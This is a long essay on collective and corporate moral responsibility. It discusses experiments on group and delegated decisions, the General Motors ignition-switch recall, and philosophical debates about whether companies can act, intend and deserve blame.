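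Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. The members of a group chose simultaneously, and each could again take €10 or nothing, whatever the others did. If even one of them took the money, all eight mice died. This time 58.6% took the money, and the mice in all sixteen groups died. A gap as large as that between 46.0% and 58.6% would occur by chance about one time in twenty-five.

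Under the rule, nearly all the mice would have died even if nobody had become more willing to kill. If each of eight people takes the money with probability 0.45, roughly the rate among people deciding alone, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.55⁸, or 0.8%, so at least one takes it 99.2% of the time. At the higher rate of 58.6%, the figure is 99.9%.

That comparison slightly understates the effect of the change in behaviour, because people in groups were deciding about eight lives and people on their own about one. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of people would take €10 if they alone decided whether eight mice died. If people behaved the same way in groups of eight, at least one would take the money in about 53% of groups. On these figures, the rule raises the death rate from 9% to 53%, and the change in behaviour raises it further to nearly 100%. However, the 8.9% comes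 from a statistical model, and nobody actually faced that choice.

The model assumes that most people make a simple calculation. Take a participant who would give up €30 to save eight mice. If the choice is hers alone, she refuses the €10. In a group, refusing saves the mice only if the other seven refuse as well. If she puts the chance of that at 10%, refusing is worth €3 to her, and she takes the money. In general, she takes it if

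chance of being pivotal × value she puts on the mice ≤ €10.

After choosing, participants estimated the chance that everyone else in their group had refused the money. Those who gave higher estimates were much less likely to have taken it. About half put the chance above 10%, but it was really about 0.2%. Even more participants would presumably have taken the money if their estimates had been accurate. Yet even among those who were certain that they weren't pivotal, 17.9% refused.

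Some participants may have wanted the money first and then persuaded themselves that their choice didn't matter. Falk and colleagues checked for this in a second experiment, where people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Onlookers with no donation to make estimated the odds, on average, about the same as participants did. This makes wholesale self-deception unlikely, though it could still explain part of the link between beliefs and choices.

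The charity version had much the same result. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed a joint donation of €120, 58.3% of members kept the money and no group donated anything. When the groups learned this and unexpectedly had to choose again, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed. In other groups, members chose one after another, knowing what earlier members had done, and 72.1% kept the money, including nearly everyone who chose after the donation was lost.

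Deciding in a group doesn't always make people more selfish. In Prolific's *Voting and (im)moral behavior*, the researcher Kajsa Hansson describes experiments in which people in groups of five voted on whether to take money from a charity. They behaved no worse than people deciding alone, and those who thought their vote was less likely to decide the outcome were no more selfish. One possible reason is that unselfish members can outvote selfish ones, whereas in Falk's groups a single selfish member could overrule the other seven.

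If the mice had died only when all eight people took the money, and each did so with probability 0.46, the mice would have died about 0.2% of the time. But requiring everyone's consent may make each person more willing to do harm. Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser had groups of three vote on a moral transgression, and found that people voted for it more often when it needed more votes. This was true even of people whose own vote was pivotal, so they weren't simply leaving it to others. They voted this way partly because they shared the guilt and partly because they liked to agree. A company that requires five signatures on a risky decision may therefore get less protection than it expects, because each signatory is reassured by the other four.

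### Hiring someone else to do it

Colleagues who vote together share responsibility as equals, but much of the work in a company passes from a superior to a subordinate. In *Self-interest through agency*, an early draft of the delegation study mentioned in the previous section, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2007) gave each principal $10 a round to divide with a stranger. Over the first eight rounds, principals who divided the money themselves shared $2.26 on average. When principals had to use one of three agents, whom they could replace after each round, recipients got an average of $1.70. The gap had widened by rounds five to eight, when the averages were $2.32 and $1.11. In those rounds, the typical recipient got about $1.50 when the principal chose directly and ten cents or less when an agent did.

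Principals didn't have to ask agents to be selfish. An agent earned 20 cents from each principal who picked her and lost 10 cents for each who didn't, however she divided the money. But principals returned 93% of the time to an agent who had shared nothing, and only 39% of the time to one who had shared $5. In two of the seven sessions in one version, the agents were generous or erratic, and principals struggled to find a reliably selfish one. A real employer has more candidates to choose from. In the published study, which added two experiments, Hamman and colleagues found that recipients often got close to nothing when agents decided.

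Participants then rated how responsible they felt for what recipients got, on a scale from −2 to 2. Principals who had chosen directly averaged 0.73, and those who had used agents averaged −0.13. The agents averaged 0.69, although Hamman and colleagues had expected them to feel that they were only doing a job. But the agents who shared most were the most likely to lose their principals.

The people who lose out also tend to blame the subordinate. In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), one member of a group of four could give everybody 5 points, or take 9 for himself and 9 for a partner and leave the other two with 1 each. He could also let the partner choose. One of those two could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the others. Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the partner chose it, they lost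 1.31 and the partner lost 3.96.

Participants seem to have expected delegation to protect them from punishment, since 17% of deciders delegated when nobody could punish and 56% did when the losers could. Bartling and Fischbacher also ran a version in which the decider could not choose the unfair split himself, so delegating was his only chance of getting it. The losers still took only 1.53 points from him, compared with 2.85 from the partner. Leaving the choice to a die protected deciders less. They lost 2.98 points when the die produced the unfair split, presumably because nobody can punish a die. A board that sets a demanding profit target and leaves the chief executive to meet it may gain protection similar to that of delegating to a partner, whether or not it intends to.

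It is less clear whom people blame when several equals decide in turn. In a 2015 experiment by Bartling and others, participants most heavily punished the person whose choice settled the outcome. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, repeated the experiment with 270 people and some changes, such as preselecting one of the two options, and found that the first person to choose the unequal split received the most punishment. Kraus also reports that a 2024 experiment by Bhatia and colleagues found the original pattern in larger groups, although many participants punished hardly anyone. People evidently use several rules of thumb, and small changes in procedure affect which one they apply.

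### What strangers in a laboratory leave out

Most of these participants were students who didn't know one another, couldn't talk and had no ongoing relationship. Colleagues can talk, and an engineer who says early on that the valve is unacceptable may change what everyone else thinks is normal. She may also be outvoted and ostracised, as Hazlitt expected. An employee has a career at stake instead of €10, which could make her more careful about causing harm or more reluctant to object.

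The rule in Falk's experiment was also extreme, because it let any one person cause the harm. Some factories have the opposite rule, and let any worker on an assembly line stop the line. Everybody in the laboratory knew exactly what the harm was, so the experiments didn't test how people behave when they lack that knowledge, which could well be the larger problem in a big firm. The experiments show that people sometimes behave worse when they share or delegate a decision, but we can't use them to predict how much worse the managers of a car company will behave.

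Falk and Szech's *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2016), an article from the University of Chicago research network HCEO, advises organisations to "attribute individual responsibility" to their members. This is sensible, but Bartling and Fischbacher's results suggest that naming one person as responsible for safety also gives everybody above her someone to blame.

### The General Motors ignition switch

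In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, because the ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn it while the car was moving. This stopped the engine, cut power assistance to the steering and brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating. The company's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. General Motors hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade.

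One engineer, Raymond DeGiorgio, played a considerable part in this. He was in charge of the switch and approved it in 2002 although he knew it fell short of the company's own specification. He had signed one email "tired of the switch from hell".

Missing knowledge explains much of what happened next. Drivers and journalists reported stalling cars soon after the Cobalt went on sale in 2004. The engineers who handled the complaints classed them as a matter of customer convenience, since a driver could still steer and brake with some effort. They didn't realise that the airbags would fail too, although other people at General Motors knew how the airbags got their power. The engineers had decided that safety was not at stake, so they looked at the cost. A better switch would have cost about 90 cents a car, by one estimate, and in 2005 they closed an inquiry because no solution offered "an acceptable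 business case".

In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. Investigators later noticed that airbags were failing in older Cobalts but not in newer ones, and the parts records didn't explain why. One of them asked DeGiorgio whether the switch had changed, and he said it hadn't. He told Valukas that he didn't remember approving the change. A Wisconsin state trooper had linked the switch to the airbags in a 2007 report on a crash that killed two teenagers, and General Motors had a copy in its files. The company learned in 2013 that there were two versions of the switch, after an engineer working for a dead driver's family compared an old one with a new one.

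The problem also went through a long series of committees, whose members each contributed little and felt that their own part was not pivotal. Witnesses told Valukas that they had raised it and proposed solutions, which were then abandoned in some other group. He wrote that "no single person owned any decision". Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and nobody intends to carry it out. Another witness described the "GM salute", arms crossed and fingers pointing at other people.

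Some individuals may still have been pivotal. If DeGiorgio had answered truthfully about the part, the investigation would probably have been much shorter, and a stubborn engineer on one of the committees might have forced a recall. Unlike Falk's participants, who overestimated their influence, many people at General Motors may have underestimated theirs.

Little of this reached the company's leaders. Its lawyers were settling claims over the crashes, but settlements below $5 million did not need the general counsel's approval. Valukas found that the board had not heard about the switch before the recall. Taxpayers had also owned a large part of the company without knowing about the switch. The United States Treasury was the largest shareholder for most of the period after the government rescued General Motors in 2009, and it sold its last shares two months before the recall.

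Few people were held responsible for the defective ignition switch. General Motors dismissed fifteen employees, including DeGiorgio, the engineer who designed it. In 2015 the company agreed to pay $900 million to resolve a criminal case, and prosecutors charged no individual. A Delaware judge dismissed a *Caremark* claim against the directors because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. The old General Motors had gone bankrupt in 2009, and its successor had bought the business free of most old claims. The successor relied on that protection in court until an appeals court weakened it in 2016, though the compensation fund also paid people hurt before the bankruptcy.

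Valukas's account has critics. His law firm had worked for General Motors before, and Senator Richard Blumenthal called his report "the best report money can buy". It is also convenient for senior people if nobody was responsible for any decision. Prosecutors were harsher about the final years. According to the statement of facts that General Motors accepted in 2015, some of its staff knew by about the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, and the company concealed this until the recall. Missing knowledge is therefore a good explanation for the early delay but not for the last two years.

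### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article about public officials, the philosopher Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether she had an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected blaming everyone, which here would treat DeGiorgio and the person who cleaned his office alike. He also rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which would mean blaming Barra for a switch that the company had approved twelve years before she became chief executive.

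When eight people share a task, each can bear more than an eighth of the responsibility for it. Otherwise, a murderer could shed most of his guilt by recruiting seven accomplices. Criminal courts can convict every accomplice of the whole crime. With compensation, if two companies together owe a victim $1 million, a court can sometimes make either one pay it all, but the victim can't collect more than that. Because damages are a fixed sum, people often assume that responsibility is too, and that sharing a task reduces each person's part of it.

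The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked the same assumption in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but who together cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no noticeable difference by itself. The saleswoman can't excuse herself just because her share is only 0.004 of an injury, though she has a good excuse if she doesn't know about the valve.

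In Falk's groups, about five people in eight took the money on average. Each could say that the mice would have died anyway because the other four took it too. If that excused one of them, it would excuse all five, and nobody would be responsible for deaths that five people knowingly caused. More plausibly, each is fully responsible for all eight deaths.

Someone who judges acts only by their consequences can object that refusing would have cost her €10 and almost certainly saved nothing. Ordinary judgments partly support this objection. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, found that people hold someone less responsible when others could easily have taken her place. But Andrew Fastow, who helped to hide Enron's losses as its finance chief and later went to prison, didn't think this excused him. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have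 just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He seems to be right. Having a willing replacement may weaken a person's reason to refuse, but it doesn't make the replacement responsible for something he never did.

Several people can be fully responsible without deserving equal blame. DeGiorgio knew more and did more than an engineer who attended one meeting about stalling cars.

### When the blame runs short

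Asking Thompson's questions sometimes identifies nobody who deserves much blame. This is not a problem if the harm was a pure accident. It is more troubling when the members of an organisation together had enough knowledge and power to prevent the harm, but no single member could reasonably have done so. Philosophers call this a responsibility shortfall.

A large water heater company's products could burn children without anyone being to blame, if its staff all followed sensible rules and the board had a reporting system that any expert would have approved. An investigator should check each person's excuse before concluding that there is such a shortfall in responsibility, because someone may be to blame for her own ignorance. A manager who told staff not to put bad news in writing, for example, can't excuse herself by saying she never read any. But a well-meant system can fail in ways that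 its designers may have been unable to foresee.

A shortfall can also occur when everybody is a little at fault. Fifty people might each forget a phone call or skim a report, and together cause a hundred deaths. We would not blame any of them the way we would blame someone who knowingly caused those deaths. We also can't add up fifty small faults to make one large one, for the same reason that we couldn't divide the murderer's guilt by eight. If responsibility is not a fixed sum, the individual shares don't have to add up to any particular total.

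Some philosophers would assign the remaining blame to the company itself, which makes sense only if a company can deserve blame. In later work, Thompson suggests a more practical approach, which is to make particular people responsible for the design of the organisation, including finding where information gets lost. This wouldn't identify anyone to blame for the first injury. But once an investigation has shown that the engineer's reports never reach the board, anyone who has the job of fixing that and does nothing can be blamed for the next injury.

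## Whether a company can act and intend apart from its members

When nobody inside a company is much to blame for a harm, people may want to blame the company itself. That makes sense only if the company acted, and did so for reasons. A river that floods a village causes harm without intending to. According to the argument from incapacity, a company is no more blameworthy than the river, and any intentions we seem to find in the company belong to the people who work there.

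### French and the organisation chart

In the 1970s Gulf Oil ran an advertisement that blamed the energy crisis on almost everyone. This annoyed Tom Wicker, a New York Times columnist, who blamed Gulf Oil for the crisis and nearly every other social ill. In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that an accusation like Wicker's could be literally true of a company, without having to be translated into accusations against particular people.

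A set of university lecture notes on his argument, *Corporate Moral Agency*, begins with his distinction between finding out who caused something and holding someone accountable for it. People can be accountable only if they owe somebody an answer. French's case for corporate accountability goes roughly like this:

1. Someone is accountable for an event if they caused it and either intended it or brought it about directly by an intentional act.
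2. A company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's.
3. When people act within that structure and carry out an established company policy, we can truly say that the company acted, and that it acted for its own reasons.
4. Those reasons can differ from the reasons of everyone who took part.
5. So a company can act intentionally, and can be accountable for what it does.

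French compares the decision structure to chess. A player pushes a piece of wood across a board, and under the rules the same movement puts a king in check. Similarly, when an executive signs a paper, the same event can also be a company joining a cartel.

Suppose a committee at the water heater company votes against a recall. One member wants to go home, another is afraid of her boss, and a third owns shares. None of these motives is the company's reason. If the committee had the authority to decide and followed a policy of recalling only products that break a safety rule, French would say the company refused the recall because no safety rule required it.

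French's test gives odd results when people break the rules on the company's behalf. Volkswagen presumably had no written policy of cheating on emissions tests, so the cheating might not count as Volkswagen's act at all. French could answer that a company's real policy is whatever its managers reward. That is reasonable, but it means we can't learn a company's intentions just by reading its documents, and somebody has to decide which habits amount to a policy.

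French first concluded that companies were "full-fledged moral persons", with the usual rights and duties. Even philosophers who agreed that companies could be responsible thought this went too far. Thomas Donaldson pointed out that a cat about to attack a mouse acts intentionally, and we could say the same of a computer sorting a list of names, but neither is a moral person. He also asked whether anyone wanted companies to vote, and what it would mean for a company to worship as it pleased.

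By 1995 French had retreated to calling companies moral "actors". An actor in his sense must be able to act intentionally, to consider rational arguments about its intentions, and to change its behaviour when events or critics show that it is doing harm. He also stopped explaining a company's intentions by its desires and beliefs, and said instead that to intend something is to plan it. This made his position easier to defend, since a company's desires are hard to locate but its plans are often written down.

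### Whose hand signed the order

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez rejected all of this in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983). Leaving aside negligence and omissions, he holds that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever originated it. To originate an act, a person must form the intention or plan, perhaps with help, and carry it out by moving a body she directly controls. A company has no body, so it cannot originate an act in this sense. The manager who signs an order to keep selling the heaters moves her own hand, and the plan is in her head or her colleagues' heads. On this view, French redescribes the manager's act and then attributes it to the company.

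A crime boss can be responsible for a murder without touching the gun, so the bodily requirement may look too strict. Velasquez can reply that the boss and the gunman originated the killing together, since the boss moved his lips to give the order. But even if several people can originate an act together, it doesn't follow that the gang originated it too, as a further agent.

Another philosopher, Patricia Werhane, tried to explain company actions without a corporate body by treating them as secondary. In her view, a company acts through the people it authorises, much as a client acts through a lawyer. The comparison is imperfect because a client hires the lawyer herself, while a company can't authorise anybody until some person acts for it. Velasquez can then ask who authorised that person, and the answer will always be other people.

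French's later account, which explained corporate intentions by plans instead of desires, did not satisfy Velasquez either. In 2003 he argued that the intentions we attribute to companies are "as if" intentions, like those we attribute to a thermostat when we say it "wants" the room at 20 degrees. He thought that even elaborate procedures can't give an organisation real intentions, partly because real intentions belong to a conscious mind. This raises the separate question of whether conscience requires feeling.

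Denis Arnold answered with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared intention. Two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, their plans fit together, and both know all this. This requires no group mind. Arnold thought a company's decision structure could combine its employees' intentions in the same way. The account describes a small team well, but David Ronnegard objected that Bratman's conditions would have to hold for every member of a company, and few employees of a large company have heard of most of its plans.

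Werhane and French both held that a company sometimes bears a responsibility that nobody could redistribute to the individuals involved, even in principle. Garrett (1989) notes that this claim is the key step in Werhane's case for treating companies as agents, while French offered it as indirect evidence that they are persons. The claim goes beyond saying that companies act, because a company might act even if all the blame belonged to the people in it.

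### A nexus of contracts

Many economists would say that French and Velasquez were arguing about an entity that doesn't exist. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a "nexus" for contracts among individuals. On their account, the bakery company is where agreements with bakers, flour merchants, lenders and shareholders meet. They thought it made little sense to ask which of these people are inside the firm. To them, asking what the firm wants is like asking what the wheat market wants, since both outcomes result from many people pursuing their own aims.

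A flour merchant who supplies a bakery company has a contract with the company, not with its bakers or shareholders. Only a legal person can make a contract, so the company must exist in law before it can make any, and it can't consist only of its contracts. But this shows only that the company is a legal person, and ships and rivers can be legal persons without having any plans.

Pettit replies more directly in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*. Jensen and Meckling's followers reason that companies are not agents because companies and markets both consist of contracts, and markets are not agents. Pettit says the same reasoning would show that animals are not agents, because animals and trees both consist of cells, and trees are not agents. In his view, whether something is an agent depends on how its parts are organised.

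Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher who has worked on this subject with Christian List, defines an agent by what it does. He imagines a robot on a table that detects bottles lying on their sides and stands them up. It makes mistakes if someone turns off the lights or shows it a photograph of a fallen bottle. But in normal conditions it keeps to a purpose, forms reliable representations of its surroundings, and acts on them to achieve that purpose. Pettit thinks this is enough to make the robot an agent, and that companies meet the same standard.

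The nexus theory, which treats a company as a set of contracts, obscures a real difference between a company and a market. If someone tells a bakery's board that its plan to open a second shop would breach the terms of its loan, the board can change the plan. A wheat market also responds to evidence, since prices rise after a bad harvest, but the market has no purpose that a higher price serves, and nobody can point out to it that two of its aims conflict.

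However, the standard is low. Cats and the robot both meet it easily, and we don't resent either. The company's purposes and representations might also be just those of the people on its board.

### Three directors and a valve

In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Quinton defended the old view that a group thinks whatever all or most of its members think. If so, we could learn everything about a company's opinions by polling the right people. List and Pettit's main argument against this view starts from a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed in courts with several judges.

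Suppose the water heater company's board has three directors. They agree that the company should recall the heaters if and only if the danger is serious, a new valve would fix it, and the company can afford the recall.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the new valve work? | Is the cost bearable? | Recall the heaters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
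| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director opposes the recall because they think one of the necessary conditions is missing, so each director's views are consistent. But they disagree about which condition is missing, so a majority accepts each one. If the board decides every question by majority vote, it will hold that the danger is serious, that the valve works, that the cost is bearable, and that these three things together require a recall, but also that there should be no recall. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

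The board might not notice the problem for months. In January it tells its insurers that the danger is serious. In March it approves the new valve, and in May it reports to its bank that the company could afford to fit one to every heater. In June all three directors vote against a recall. The insurers and the bank may reasonably ask what the company thinks, and nobody will want to rely on its word if it can't answer.

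The directors can restore consistency by dropping one of their earlier judgments, for instance by deciding that the danger isn't serious, which would overrule B and C. Or they can keep those judgments and order the recall, which would overrule every director. Either way, the company ends up with at least one opinion that most of its directors reject.

Boards sometimes leave the contradiction unresolved, telling the regulator one thing and the shareholders another. But a company that did this all the time would be a poor agent by Pettit's definition, and banks would have reason not to want it as a customer.

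### Why a cleverer voting rule won't help

A different way of counting votes might seem to solve the problem, but List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty is general. A small example shows why. Reduce the conditions for a recall to two, that the danger is serious and that the valve works. Director A accepts both, B accepts only the danger, and C accepts only the valve. Each of these statements then has exactly two supporters:

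- The danger is serious.
- The valve works.
- It is false that both of the above are true.

Suppose the board wants a rule that gives every director equal weight, treats every statement the same way, and decides each one only by who supports it. Two votes must then have the same effect each time, so the board has to accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them and has to take a side on every question, it also contradicts itself, because it holds that the danger is not serious and that the valve doesn't work, but also that the danger is serious and the valve works. So no such rule can work for every set of consistent opinions the directors might hold.

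The board can avoid this problem by giving something up. It can require unanimity, but then it will often have no opinion, even when it has to make a decision. It can let one director decide everything. Or it can stop deciding each statement solely by the directors' views on that statement. For example, it can vote on the conditions for a recall and deduce from the results whether to order one. List and Franz Dietrich later proved a related result that doesn't require the board to treat all statements alike, provided the statements are connected closely enough.

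How often the problem arises depends on how the directors' opinions are distributed. If each of three directors has a 70% chance of accepting each of three conditions, with every judgment independent of the others, a majority will accept each condition while a majority opposes the recall about 21% of the time. The pattern in the table, where no director wants the recall, comes up only about 2% of the time. Directors who talk to one another will probably agree more often than this, but they make hundreds of connected decisions, so a board that has to keep its decisions consistent should expect to run into the problem eventually.

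### Grave matter, full knowledge and full consent

If a company can have opinions that none of its members hold, it may be able to deserve blame that none of them deserve. Pettit borrows his conditions for responsibility from the old catechisms, which taught that a serious sin requires grave matter, full knowledge and full consent. In his version, an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it is autonomous and faces better and worse options, has the understanding and evidence to judge which is better, and has enough control to act on that judgment.

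He thinks companies can meet all these conditions. The water heater company certainly faces a significant choice, and the discursive dilemma is supposed to show that it can be autonomous. As for judging the options, any director who can ask herself whether leaving the valves in place is wrong can put that question on the agenda, and the board can vote on it. This leaves open whether such a vote amounts to weighing moral reasons.

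It is harder to show that a company controls what it does. Thomas Aquinas, defending Innocent IV's decision about excommunication, argued that if some members of a group do wrong the fault is theirs, and if all of them do it the fault is divided among them, so none is left for the group. In Pettit's modern version of the difficulty, individuals carry out everything a company does and control their own actions, so if only one agent can control an action, the company controls nothing. It doesn't help to say that the company gave the orders, because individuals did that too.

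He answers that two things at different levels can both control an outcome. If someone boils water in a sealed flask until the glass cracks, one particular molecule makes the crack. But if that molecule had been elsewhere, another would almost certainly have cracked the glass, because the water was boiling. The boiling therefore explains why the glass cracked at all, even though the molecule explains why it cracked at that spot. Likewise, the company is responsible for having arranged matters so that someone would cancel the recall, and the clerk who cancels it is responsible for being the one who did.

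People sometimes excuse what they did for a company by saying that someone else would have willingly done it in their place. Pettit takes that as evidence that the company was in control. He doesn't think it excuses the clerk, who could have refused, but it would explain how she and the company can both be responsible without dividing the blame between them.

The analogy is limited because boiling water doesn't act for reasons. A company has the control Pettit requires only if its judgments affect what happens, so that a vote for the recall would have led someone to carry it out. Some companies fail this test, as General Motors did whenever a meeting ended in the nod that Mary Barra described. On Pettit's conditions, a company that often behaves like this is less fit to be held responsible, much as we might excuse a person whose limbs don't respond to her decisions. The people who should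 have fixed the company would not have that excuse, though.

### Who runs the procedure

Pettit illustrates the whole argument with a worker-owned firm. The workers have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution, and their opinions follow the same pattern as those in the table. Everyone privately opposes the sacrifice, but the chair takes a vote on each condition, announces that the workers have decided to give up the money, and congratulates them on their solidarity. The spouses of the lowest-paid workers are furious. Pettit thinks the spouses can blame only the firm, since each worker, including the chair, opposed the sacrifice and could not have foreseen the result of the procedure.

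This firm is peculiar because nobody in it asks whether anyone wants the result. Once the chair announces the result, any worker can object, and they can all vote again. If they learn that everyone opposes the sacrifice and make it anyway, each of them has chosen to let the procedure stand, and the spouses can blame them for that. The first such result can surprise the members, but they are responsible for keeping the procedure after that.

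A defender might say that members of a large company can't simply vote again. An employee in one department has to take the board's decisions as given, and so, to some extent, does a new director who inherits contracts and published commitments. This is true, but Velasquez could reply that people signed those contracts and other people choose to honour them. The directors also still have control even if changing course would be expensive.

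List and Pettit say that a company's opinions supervene on what its members think and do, meaning that the company's opinions can't change unless something changes among the members. A tomato's colour supervenes on its molecules in the same way. When the board votes on the conditions and deduces the conclusion from them, the directors' votes completely determine the result. The theorem does rule out deriving the company's view on every question from the members' views on that question alone.

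It is debatable whether this amounts to autonomy. Suppose a couple agree to let a coin decide between two restaurants, and to go to a third if it lands on its edge. The coin lands on its edge, so they go somewhere neither of them wanted. Nobody would say that a new agent chose the restaurant. Pettit could answer that the coin doesn't pursue a purpose or respond to evidence, while a company's procedures do both, which is what made the robot an agent. That is fair, but it relies on his definition of an agent. The discursive dilemma shows only that a company's judgments can differ from its members' judgments, and having a will requires more than that.

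The dilemma also doesn't arise when one person decides everything. The small water heater firm holds whatever opinions its owner holds, so it is consistent whenever she is. A company that Henry Ford dominates may not be much more autonomous. List and Pettit's argument therefore works best for companies where several people share power, which are also the ones where individual responsibility is hardest to identify.

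Pettit also argues that companies are more than robots because they can speak for themselves. Someone who says "I intend to be there" is usually making up her mind rather than reporting a discovery about it, so she can't excuse herself later by saying that she misread it. When a company's officers sign a loan agreement, they commit the company in the same way, and shareholders can't escape the debt by claiming that the officers were mistaken about what the company intended. This explains why banks can do business with companies. But a person still has to decide to make the company's promise and to keep it, so the argument won't persuade anyone who already accepts Velasquez's view of action.

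### How much of Volkswagen is the agent

All these examples involve a handful of people round a table. A 2023 article in the journal *Law and Philosophy* grants that small groups can be agents and asks whether a company like Volkswagen can be one. It starts with an example in which three pirates seize a ship and enslave the crew. The pirates agree to go south, and one of them turns the wheel while the crew scrubs the deck. The pirates may be a group agent, but the crew had no part in the decision, so it would be strange to say that everyone on board turned the ship.

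Most Volkswagen employees were in a similar position during the emissions fraud. They fitted seats, cooked lunches and replaced light bulbs, and the people behind the fraud hid it from them. Pettit says that members of a company commit to standing behind what its spokespersons say. The critic replies that an electrician agrees to do electrical work for a wage and has no reason to promise anything more, least of all support for crimes she has never heard of. She knows that the executives have authority to bind the company, but its suppliers know this too, and that doesn't make them part of the company.

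It is also hard to draw the boundary between a company and outsiders using French's decision structure. The critic imagines Gustav, who trims trees on Volkswagen's payroll until the company dismisses him and hires his new tree-trimming firm. He cuts the same trees under the same instructions, but his work has apparently stopped being Volkswagen's act. Bratman tries to include ordinary workers by saying that they cooperate with rules that the leaders set, even if only for the money. But Gustav also cooperates with these rules as a contractor when he signs in at the gate and sends his invoice.

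The critic concludes that defenders of corporate agency face a dilemma. If the agent is the whole workforce, most of the people blamed took no part in the wrongdoing. If it is only the management, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming its managers.

It isn't obvious that every employee has to take part in the company's agency. A person kicks a ball with her foot, though the foot contributes nothing to her decisions. Perhaps Volkswagen's seat fitters are to the company roughly what feet are to a person. Seat fitters and electricians can work for an agent without being part of its mind. If so, the critic's point about commitment is an objection to Pettit's account of membership but not to his claim that the company is an agent.

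A defender can also deny that blaming the company is just another way of blaming its managers. When managers leave, the company keeps its committees, records, habits and money. Barra was not in charge of General Motors when it approved the ignition switch, and some of the people who approved it had left by the time the company ordered the recall. Someone who says that General Motors took more than a decade to fix the switch is therefore not talking about any one group of managers.

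If this reply is right, however, List and Pettit may have found real agents in business, but those agents are not necessarily the legal persons that get sued. When a new General Motors took over the bankrupt one's business, the legal person changed, but many of the same engineers went to the same meetings and used the same misleading parts records. If the agent is the organisation that makes the decisions, it survived the bankruptcy and was never identical with either registered company. A multinational with hundreds of subsidiaries raises the opposite problem, since one organisation may make decisions for hundreds of legal persons.

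### Hasnas and the Knicks

The legal scholar John Hasnas thinks the debate began with a loaded question. Philosophers list the characteristics of a moral agent and then ask whether a company has them, which he compares to asking someone whether he still beats his spouse. The question assumes that a company, like a child, a computer or an alien, is a definite thing that might have such characteristics. Hasnas says that a company's name, like "the White House", "Congress" or "the New York Knicks", refers to an indefinite and constantly changing collection of people, related by formal and informal arrangements. We can say that the Knicks play lousy defence, as long as we remember that this is shorthand for a statement about basketball players.

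Human beings replace most of their cells and remain definite enough to blame, so changing parts can't be the whole problem with treating a company as an agent. Unclear boundaries can't be either, since mountains exist even though nobody can say exactly where one starts. Hasnas has a stronger argument when he says that claims about companies are shorthand for longer claims about people. If he can always supply the longer claim, we don't need to count companies among the things that act.

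The discursive dilemma makes it harder, but not impossible, for Hasnas to translate claims about a company into claims about its members. When the board commits the company to a recall that no director wants, "the company thinks a recall is necessary" can't be shorthand for "some directors think so". Hasnas would need a longer version, such as "the directors voted on three questions, having agreed to accept whatever followed from the answers". For a single decision, that translation is accurate and seems to leave nothing out.

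Describing a company only through its members becomes less useful when the subject is twenty years of decisions by people who mostly never met. LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, quotes List and Pettit's claim that we can think of group agents as "autonomous realities" because they show patterns that we would miss if we looked only at individuals. A historian who described every vote and memo at General Motors, but never mentioned that the company treated stalling as a matter of customer convenience, would have left out what a reader most needs to know. Hasnas can accept this, since he has never denied that speaking of a company as an agent is convenient shorthand. The disagreement is over whether something is real because our best explanations need to mention it, and philosophers disagree about that in many subjects besides business.

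Hasnas would rather ask what difference it makes to hold companies morally responsible. He thinks this is mainly a question about punishment and has to be answered on other grounds.

### If it is only a useful way of talking

Someone who finds Velasquez or Hasnas more convincing can still talk about what companies want. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means predicting something's behavior by treating it as though it had beliefs and aims. People often do this with chess computers, and a player who doesn't consider what the program is trying to do will lose more quickly.

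Much of corporate agency remains on these terms. A supplier can predict that a company will switch to a cheaper rival, even if its purchasing manager retires. The company's promises remain binding, because a party to a contract must be a legal person but need not have a mind. An investigator can also say that General Motors had a false belief about the ignition switch and ask which procedures produced it. She might also say that the company can't keep its beliefs consistent, and recommend a better voting procedure.

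If the company's intentions are only a convenient description of what people did, then the company can't deserve any blame that they don't. When fifty people each make a small, forgivable mistake and a child is scalded as a result, her parents may sue the company and win, but on this view there is nobody for them to blame for the whole injury. That result is unpleasant, but it may be correct, since our wish for a culprit doesn't show that there is one.

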